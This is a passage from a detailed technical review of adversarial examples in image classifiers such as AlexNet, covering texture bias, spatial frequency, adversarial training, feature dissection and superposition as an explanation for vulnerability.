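A low R means that a perturbation changes the layer's output only a little compared with the normal differences between images. By this measure, AlexNet's first few layers were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but its later layers were not robust. So any fragile patterns AlexNet relies on are probably combinations that its later layers compute, rather than the simple patterns that its first filters detect.

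Transfer on ImageNet fits the account less well than transfer on CIFAR-10. If a perturbation is made of the target class's patterns, other networks should often assign the target label too, as Nakkiran's ResNet-18s did for 52 to 82% of PGD's perturbations. Between ImageNet networks this seldom happened, either in Liu and colleagues' tests or with AlexNet's "sea lion" perturbation. With 1,000 categories to separate, networks of different designs may learn different fragile patterns. The perturbations may also depend partly on something other than the data, such as the overlap of features inside a network, which is the cause proposed in the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

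A relabelling experiment on AlexNet could help separate these possibilities. A researcher would perturb ImageNet's training photographs so that one AlexNet assigns them to wrong categories, then train a second AlexNet and a network of another design on the perturbed photographs, using the wrong categories as labels. If the perturbations consist of patterns that any network can learn, both new networks should classify unaltered photographs well above chance. If only the second AlexNet does, the patterns are useful mainly to networks built like AlexNet. If neither does, the perturbations exploit the particular weights of the first AlexNet.

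## Texture, spatial frequency and adversarially trained AlexNets

Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by how they behave, so the definition doesn't specify what they look like in a photograph. Two common suggestions are that they are textures, such as fur, or fine detail that people overlook. Researchers have tested both ideas on AlexNet and other networks. They have also compared the features of an ordinary AlexNet with those of one trained to be harder to fool.

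### Texture, shape and spatial frequency

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as elephant skin, where one patch looks much like the next. A photograph of many bottles side by side also counts as a texture, although a single bottle doesn't. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

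Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image. The gradual change from a bright sky to a dark sea has a low frequency, and the hairs of a cat's coat have a high one. Textures and shapes can both contain low or high frequencies. Broad zebra stripes are a texture of fairly low frequency, while the sharp edge of a ship's hull contains high frequencies.

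A pattern is fragile because it is weak, not because it is a texture or has a high frequency. If a zebra's stripes differ by 150 grey levels, a perturbation of two levels can't remove them. But if photographs in one category are, on average, one grey level brighter on the left than on the right, a change of one level on each side reverses that pattern, even though its frequency is very low. A wave that rises and falls by one grey level across a whole AlexNet input has an L2 norm of about 1.1 at almost any frequency, and a perturbation of that size can erase it.

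### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks classify an image by its shape or its texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. They used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, clock and truck, and in 1,200 of the images the shape and texture came from different categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The team converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16.

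When the answer was either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time. AlexNet therefore preferred texture, but less strongly than the other three networks tested. GoogLeNet chose the shape 31.2% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the test with the same images and got only 26.4% shape choices for AlexNet. This figure is probably lower than Geirhos and colleagues' because they used Caffe's version of AlexNet, while Chen and colleagues used PyTorch's. Both teams used PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, and their results for it agree almost exactly (22.1% and 22.2%). Two AlexNets with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on texture.

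These percentages exclude images that a network classified as neither the shape nor the texture. In Chen and colleagues' test, these were 27 to 44% of the images, depending on the network.

A network can do well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature responds only to a small square of the image. With squares of 17 x 17 pixels, a BagNet reached 80.3% top-5 accuracy, about the same as Caffe's copies of AlexNet.

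To test whether the preference for texture comes from the data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both networks had the same design, so the preference must come largely from the training photographs.

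The new network was more robust than the ordinary one to several distortions, including noise, but less robust to blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both the repainted and the original photographs had a lower error score of 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues tested these networks' robustness only to corruption, not to adversarial perturbations.

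### Unrecognisable images that AlexNet labels with confidence

Local patterns also dominate when an attacker starts without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images in which people recognise nothing but which Caffe's slightly altered AlexNet assigns to a category with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Keep the best image so far for each of the 1,000 categories.
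2. Pick one of these images and change it at random.
3. Give the new image to the network.
4. Wherever it scores higher than a category's current best image, put it in that image's place.

The result depended on how the algorithm stored the images. In one version, each pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise. The images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the intended category was only 21.59%, though the network's confidence reached at least 99% for 45 categories. In the other version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position. Changing the formula alters many pixels together and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11%, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

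Many of the formula-based images contain a recognisable feature of their category. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" combines orange with the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many images repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object. Their interpretation agrees with AlexNet's choices on the cat with elephant skin.

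Other networks often respond to the same patterns. Two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, each gave the intended label to about 64% of the images evolved on the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the rates were 17.3% and 20.7%. By contrast, AlexNet's "sea lion" perturbation almost never made other networks output "sea lion". The unrecognisable images have the advantages of no size limit and no real object competing for the label.

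Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network is so confident because a classifier must divide all of pixel space among its categories, although photographs fill only a small part of it. An image can be far from any photograph and still lie deep inside the region for "baseball". The network learned to reject such images, at least partly, when the team retrained it with a 1,001st category for them. Its median confidence in newly evolved images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining.

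### Can people guess the labels?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 of the formula-based images to about 200 people. Each image came with two labels, AlexNet's and one chosen at random from the other images' labels. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Even when choosing among all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to what a network will answer.

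Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how the 2019 paper counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing blindly can expect one match, so two matches counted as better than chance. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. On average, people agreed with AlexNet on about 5 of the 48 images, and nobody agreed on as many as half.

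Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments in which they varied the images and the labels on offer. The table puts their results beside the average agreement in the original experiments:

| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, one random (Zhou and Firestone) | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first and second choices (Zhou and Firestone) | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 10.1% | 2.1% |
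| Match a label to one of 8 static images (Zhou and Firestone) | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Four labels, three of them random (Dujmović and colleagues) | 49.8% | 25% |
| Four labels that all fit the image's visible features (Dujmović and colleagues) | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows explain much of the earlier agreement. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". The colour alone makes "volcano" a good guess if the other choices are random, but it doesn't help much if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People evidently used such features to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network chose one label from 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

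Dujmović and colleagues made another kind of static by starting from random pixels and following AlexNet's gradient until the network was confident of a category. People who had to pick the matching image from three did no better than chance, so they showed no agreement with the network.

Most of these images have no original photograph, so the results bear only indirectly on small perturbations. In the preprint of their paper, Zhou and Firestone (2018) doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread over a whole photograph. They suspected that this was because of the limits of human eyesight rather than the way people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main reason, because some attacks use changes that people see plainly, such as a new colour or pose.

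Small perturbations may have some effect on people too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect on human judgements. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds. They were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the perturbation pointed towards "dog", but their accuracy fell by less than 10%. The same kind of perturbation makes a network give the wrong answer with high confidence.

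### Do perturbations exploit high frequencies?

Fine detail that people barely see can predict labels, and so can coarse detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with either the fine or the coarse detail removed. With only the highest frequencies left, the pictures looked almost blank to people, but a network still reached 50% accuracy. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures were blobs of colour, and accuracy still exceeded 30%.

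Yin and colleagues measured how much each frequency raises a network's error rate by adding one wave at a time to test images. On ImageNet, the waves changed each colour channel by about 18 grey levels on average, far more than the smallest adversarial perturbations do.

| Training method | Dataset and network | Sensitivity to added waves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet; ImageNet, ResNet-50 | high at all but the lowest frequencies |
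| With random noise added | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet; ImageNet, ResNet-50 | lower at high frequencies, higher at the lowest |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | lower at high frequencies, higher at the lowest |

They also report that adversarial perturbations for ordinarily trained networks contain more high frequencies, while adversarial training shifts the perturbations towards low ones. So the claim that perturbations exploit high frequencies holds best for ordinarily trained networks, and even these are sensitive to much of the middle frequency range.

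Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency also depends on what it is compared with. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so random noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, is high-frequency by comparison. AlexNet's DeepFool perturbations are lower in frequency than random noise, judging by how much of them survived when Jetley and colleagues resized the images.

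*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and points to earlier attacks that succeeded with low frequencies alone. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) split networks' input gradients into frequencies and found that which frequencies affect the output most depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. A result for ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for AlexNet, even when both are trained on the same images.

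Frequency also doesn't fully predict which corruptions a network will learn to withstand. Fog mainly alters low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network.

### An adversarially trained AlexNet

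Adversarial training makes it possible to change a network's vulnerability and then see what else has changed. Chen and colleagues trained an AlexNet, which they call AlexNet-R, to solve this problem:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max loss(x + r, y) over all perturbations r with ‖r‖ ≤ 3

Adversarial training used seven steps of PGD to search for the worst perturbation r for each training photograph x with label y. An L2 norm of 3 corresponds to a typical change of about two grey levels per pixel value.

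Chen and colleagues trained a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 in the same way and compared each with PyTorch's ordinary version. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images and the share of shape choices in the test with conflicting cues:

| Network | No perturbation | PGD, L2 limit 3 | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.2% | 26.4% |
| AlexNet-R | 39.8% | 22.3% | 65.3% |
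| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GoogLeNet-R | 43.6% | 31.2% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50-R | 57.9% | 36.1% | 70.4% |

Ordinary AlexNet misclassifies almost every photograph under this attack, while AlexNet-R still gets right 56% of the photographs it classifies correctly without the attack. However, AlexNet-R is nearly 17 points less accurate than ordinary AlexNet on unperturbed photographs. The 22.3% figure probably overestimates AlexNet-R's robustness, because the test used the same seven-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

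AlexNet-R recognises few photographs that the ordinary network doesn't. Both networks correctly classify the same 17,693 of the 50,000 validation images, which is about 89% of those AlexNet-R gets right. Adversarial training mostly removed correct classifications, presumably those that depended on fragile patterns.

Chen and colleagues used the 17,693 shared images to test how the two networks respond to other changes. Both networks classify every unaltered image correctly. The researchers removed shape by cutting each image into a grid of patches and shuffling them, and removed texture by reducing the image to pure black and white.

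| Change to the images | AlexNet | AlexNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.6% | 16.9% |
| Pure black and white | 20.1% | 35.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| JPEG compression | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Fog | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| Altered contrast | 18.1% | 1.9% |

Shuffling hurts AlexNet-R more, as one would expect if it relies on shape. But it is still poor at recognising shapes. When Chen and colleagues repainted the photographs in random styles, AlexNet-R classified only 9.1% of them correctly, against 6.3% for the ordinary network.

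The rest of the table matches what Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes AlexNet more accurate under noise, which has a large share of high frequencies, but leaves it with very low accuracy under fog and altered contrast, which affect mostly low ones. GoogLeNet-R and ResNet-50-R also did very poorly under fog, but adversarial training lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 56.4% to 26.6% for GoogLeNet and from 45.7% to 33.6% for ResNet-50. A network can therefore become more resistant to adversarial perturbations without becoming more resistant to high-frequency noise.

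### What changed inside AlexNet

The filters of AlexNet-R are smoother than those of the ordinary AlexNet. Chen and colleagues measured this by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights in a filter. The average over the convolutional layers fell from 110.2 in the ordinary AlexNet to 63.6 in AlexNet-R. The first layer's filters also became less varied, and many of its edge detectors lost their colours. A smooth filter averages over neighbouring pixels, so pixel-by-pixel noise largely cancels out. When the team added noise of about 20 grey levels to photographs, the first layer's output became rougher in the ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed in AlexNet-R.

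This may explain the resistance to noise better than the resistance to attacks, because an ordinary AlexNet's weakness lies mainly in its later layers, as Engstrom and colleagues found. A network also doesn't need smoother filters throughout to be robust, since adversarial training slightly raised the average total variation of ResNet-50's filters, from 18.4 to 20.0.

The later layers changed too. Chen and colleagues compared each filter's output with image regions that people had labelled with about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, and named the filter after the best match. AlexNet-R had 117% more colour detectors and 7% more texture detectors than the ordinary network, but 28% fewer object detectors. It had 30 fewer detectors for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 40 more for sky. Its filters also responded to fewer concepts each, 22 on average instead of 26. Chen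 and colleagues argue that this leaves an attacker fewer inputs that can wrongly activate a filter.

AlexNet-R has more texture detectors than the ordinary AlexNet, yet it prefers shapes. To find out what the detectors do, the team switched off one filter at a time and counted how many answers changed in the test with conflicting cues. In the ordinary AlexNet, switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In AlexNet-R, the two numbers were about equal. A filter that responds to stripes can help identify a zebra's coat or trace the edge of a knife, so knowing which concept it matches best isn't enough to tell whether the network uses it for texture or shape.

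### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

Other researchers have changed the start of the network directly. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes VOneNets, convolutional networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. This stage consists of Gabor filters, which respond to short stripes of a particular width and direction. The filters' widths, directions and sizes follow measurements of real nerve cells and stay fixed during training. The stage also adds random noise similar to the variation in a cell's firing.

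The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that this front end greatly improves adversarial robustness. It also reports that removing the filters for fine stripes made the network less robust to attacks that use its weights, though more robust to blur. If high frequencies were the main weakness, removing those filters should have made the network more robust to these attacks. Some of the front end's gain in robustness may come from the random noise rather than the fixed filters.

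Matching the frequencies that people use doesn't make networks harder to fool either. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) explains that the human visual system detects striped patterns with a set of filters, each tuned to its own band of frequencies. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tests whether relying on the human band could explain why networks trained with the help of brain recordings are harder to fool. Networks biased towards the human band became easier to fool. A bias towards very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, made networks modestly harder to fool, but networks with both biases were easier to fool than networks with neither.

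### Does a preference for texture cause the vulnerability?

Adversarial training made AlexNet harder to fool and also moved its choices from texture to shape. The training could have produced both changes, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Adversarially trained networks that favor shape about equally can also differ in robustness. AlexNet-R and GoogLeNet-R choose the shape 65.3% and 65.6% of the time, but under attack AlexNet-R keeps 56% of its correct answers and GoogLeNet-R keeps 72%.

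The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs would be a cleaner test of whether the preference for texture causes vulnerability. It classified by shape 81% of the time, more often than ResNet-50-R, without any adversarial training. If the preference for texture were the main cause, this network should be at least as hard to fool as ResNet-50-R. Neither Geirhos and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues attacked it, so their experiments don't test the causal claim.

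The size of the perturbations also counts against a simple causal link. A change of two grey levels barely alters the strong, visible parts of a texture, so elephant skin still looks like elephant skin. AlexNet misclassifies the perturbed photograph anyway, so it must either rely on weak parts of the pattern that a small change can reverse or respond too steeply to small changes in the strong parts.

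The shift towards shape could then be a side effect of adversarial training, which penalises reliance on anything that a perturbation with a norm of 3 can alter. Such a perturbation can change the faint detail in fur more easily than a large, high-contrast outline, so training reduces the influence of many textures and leaves the outlines. It should also leave high-contrast textures in use, and AlexNet-R does have slightly more texture detectors than the ordinary network, many of them for simple patterns such as stripes and bands.

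## How features are arranged inside the network and whether they interfere

Chen and colleagues named each of AlexNet's filters after the concept it matches best. This assumes a single filter has a meaning. Szegedy and colleagues had already questioned that assumption in the 2013 paper that reported the "ostrich" attack. If AlexNet's features correspond to combinations of filters instead, those combinations can overlap, and an attacker could exploit the overlap.

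### Single units and random directions

A unit is one output of a layer, such as the response of one filter. Researchers had usually studied what a unit responds to by looking at the photographs that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which combine all the units using random weights. Let φ(x) be the list of values in a layer for an image x. The score of unit i is the i-th entry of φ(x), and the score of a direction v is φ(x) · v, the sum of the units weighted by the entries of v.

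"Intriguing properties of neural networks" ranked ImageNet's validation images by how strongly each one activated a single unit in AlexNet, and also by how far its activations extended along a random direction. The top images for a random direction seemed as closely related as those for a single unit, and a convolutional network trained on MNIST gave the same result. The paper concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

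The researchers judged this evidence by eye, from rows of pictures that each show only the few highest-scoring images out of 50,000. Images that score highest on the same weighted sum probably have similar activations, so they may look alike even if the direction matches no concept people would recognise.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score:

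1. Collect images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and mark the regions above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and the labelled regions share by the area that either of them covers.
4. Count the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

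They then applied a random rotation to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 perpendicular combinations of them. The number of different concepts the layer detected fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if single units were no more meaningful than random directions.

This AlexNet had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, not ImageNet's categories. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and on another scene network. The number of detected concepts dropped in both, though less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer detectors to start with.

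The same paper suggests why the two tests disagree. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random combination of units looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the combination matched the labelled regions less well than a single unit did. The number of detected concepts is therefore better evidence than the top images, and it favours single units over random combinations. It doesn't show that every feature has its own unit, because a carefully chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit or random combination does.

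Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change how easy the network is to fool if the next layer first undoes the rotation. The logits for every possible image stay the same, and so do all the adversarial examples. A network can also learn from rotated values. Zhou and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of a scene-trained AlexNet and reached 51.7% accuracy with a rotated layer below them and 51.9% with an unrotated one. The alignment of features with units therefore matters for interpreting the network but not for attacking it. The angles between features could matter for an attack, but rotation leaves them unchanged.

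### Giving one photograph the internal values of another

An attack can aim at a hidden layer instead of a label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source photograph x and an unrelated guide photograph g, and perturbed the source until the network represented it like the guide:

minimise ‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(g)‖², with no entry of r larger than δ

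Here φₖ stands for the values in layer k. With δ = 10 grey levels, the change was hardly visible, and people could see no trace of the guide in the perturbed picture.

Sabour and colleagues first took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and perturbed one image in each pair, the source, to match the other, the guide, in CaffeNet's second fully connected layer, the last layer before the logits. CaffeNet never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the attack doesn't use labels. The other networks, which included AlexNet, gave the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases.

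The perturbed image's internal values also came close to the guide's. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, the perturbed image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours for 72% of the pairs, and at least two in common for 97%. In two statistical tests on CaffeNet, the perturbed image's values were also consistent with those of ordinary photographs near the guide. Pictures reconstructed from CaffeNet's early layers looked more like the source, while those from late layers looked more like the guide.

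On average, 54% of the adversarial images made for one network also fooled the others, but the other networks usually didn't give them the guide image's label. This matches the earlier finding that wrong labels rarely carry over between ImageNet networks.

In this attack, the error arises in the layers before AlexNet's last one. They turn a small change in the pixels into nearly the same 4,096 values that the guide photograph would produce, and the last layer gives the label that fits those values. How the last layer separates its 1,000 categories therefore can't explain this attack on its own. However, a perturbation of up to 10 grey levels is much larger than DeepFool's, so the smallest perturbations may work differently.

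### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with n values can hold only n perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. It can therefore represent more than n features if it tolerates some overlap between them, an arrangement called superposition.

Overlap does more harm when features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two values and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, so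 the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to the overlap.

Suppose that a layer holds the sum of its features' directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by that feature's strength aᵢ. To read feature j, the next layer projects this sum onto vⱼ:

readout of feature j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The second term is interference. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular.

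Three features in two dimensions are enough to produce an adversarial example. Let v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). If only feature 3 is present, with a strength of 1, the readouts are 0.71, −0.71 and 1, although features 1 and 2 are absent. Now suppose that the three strengths are the network's inputs, that its task is to name the strongest feature, and that it picks the one with the highest readout:

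| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Original readout | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Perturbation | +0.055 | −0.055 | +0.078 |
| New strength | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.078 |
| New readout | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

After a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.11, the network outputs "feature 1" even though feature 2 is still the strongest. Nearly half of the perturbation's effect comes from feature 3, which affects the choice between features 1 and 2 only because its direction overlaps with theirs.

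If the three feature directions were perpendicular, each readout would equal the strength of its feature. Changing the network's answer would then take a perturbation of size 0.14, and at that point feature 1 would be as strong as feature 2, so no adversarial example could exist.

The exact arrangement of the features matters as well as the number of dimensions. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), feature 3 would raise the first two readouts equally, so an attacker could not use it to change which is larger.

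### The perturbation that exploits the overlap best

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) generalise this example in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their synthetic task, the inputs contain evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear encoder W compresses the inputs into m < k values, and the network computes each class's logit by projecting these values onto that class's direction w.

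Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class s to class t. A perturbation r changes the m values by W r, so the gap between the two logits changes by:

(w_t − w_s) · (W r) = (Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)) · r

For a perturbation of fixed length ε, this product is largest when r points in the same direction as the vector in front of it:

r = ε · Wᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖

The attacker should therefore change each input in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two class directions. In the three-feature example this gives (1, −1, 1.41), which has the same direction as the perturbation in the table but a different length. The formula covers only two classes, and a targeted attack must also keep the scores of all other classes below the target's.

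Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations this formula gives with those that PGD finds. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero.

The agreement between the formula and PGD is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between two logits. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which mostly depends on the same gap, so the two directions should nearly coincide whether or not the features overlap. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a better test. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine with the formula's direction was 0.79 for an attack that estimates slopes from small trial steps and 0.55 for one that tries random changes and keeps those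 that help.

The experiments that vary the overlap are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size the team tested. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. When the team forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

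In these small networks, overlap between features is enough to create adversarial examples. The overlap also helps explain why a network is sensitive to particular directions, whereas the linearity argument explains only how the effects of many small changes add up.

### Shared arrangements and transfer

The most effective perturbation depends only on the overlaps between a network's feature directions, and rotating all the directions together does not change those overlaps. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same vulnerable directions in input space, even if their weights are very different.

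Whether two networks arrive at such matching arrangements may depend on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different starting weights on three versions of the synthetic task. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, the inputs of certain pairs of classes were always active together, and in the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. The team expected networks to avoid interference between features that often occur together, which would leave fewer possible arrangements.

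| Inputs | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Active in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Similarity here is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps.

Networks trained on independent inputs had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so they all relied on the same patterns, yet only 5% of their perturbations transferred. For perturbations to transfer, the networks also had to arrange those patterns alike. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to how it behaves in the data. Stevinson and colleagues instead argue that a pattern can be robust in one network but fragile in another, where it overlaps with directions that decide between classes.

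ImageNet networks may arrange their features in partly similar ways, which could explain why perturbations transfer only partly between them. But the transfer rates in the table come from copies of one small linear network. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have layers of different kinds and sizes, so their arrangements can't match exactly, and it is unclear how similar they must be for perturbations to transfer.

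### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a layer of adjustable width just before the logits of vision transformers. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 values. For each successful attack, they compared two lists that have one entry per class:

- how strongly the perturbation pushes that class's logit, according to its input gradient;
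- how much that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, calculated from the last layer's weights alone.

They left out classes s and t, because the attack determines those entries in advance. If attacks exploit the overlaps, the two lists should be correlated. In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the average correlations for attacks limited to 2 grey levels on the vision transformers, together with the results for two other designs:

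| Dimensions per class | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Part of this trend follows from the layer's width alone. When the layer has only two values, they determine all ten logits. A successful attack has to move these values at least roughly towards the target class, and there are few ways to do that in two dimensions, so a high correlation is hard to avoid. In ten dimensions, an attack can reach the target class in many ways.

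The correlations also describe only the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. A separate test on CIFAR-10 measured how accurate the vision transformers were on ordinary images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under PGD attacks of 2 grey levels:

| Dimensions per class | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
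| 0.5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues read this table as evidence that vulnerability isn't just due to reduced capacity, since the layer's width affects accuracy on corrupted images but hardly changes accuracy under attack. But the results also limit how much their own account can explain. Widening the layer to one dimension per class removed most of the overlap between class directions (the average absolute cosine fell from 0.61 to 0.12), yet PGD still fooled the network on most images. In the synthetic task, the same change eliminated adversarial examples. The image classifiers must have had other weaknesses, perhaps overlapping features in earlier layers, or something unrelated to overlap.

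A wide layer can also end up using only a few of its dimensions. The team trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without the inserted layer and varied the weight decay. They measured the effective dimension of the final representation, which has 384 values, as the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of its variation. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

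### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, proposes that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. On this view, a perturbation looks like noise because it nudges many features that are unrelated except that they overlap with the one being attacked.

Gorton and Lewis used toy networks, based on those of Elhage and colleagues, that compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. An attack on these networks succeeds to the extent that it makes the reconstruction less accurate. To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 networks on data that differed in how often features were present. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, where each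 feature interferes with only one other.

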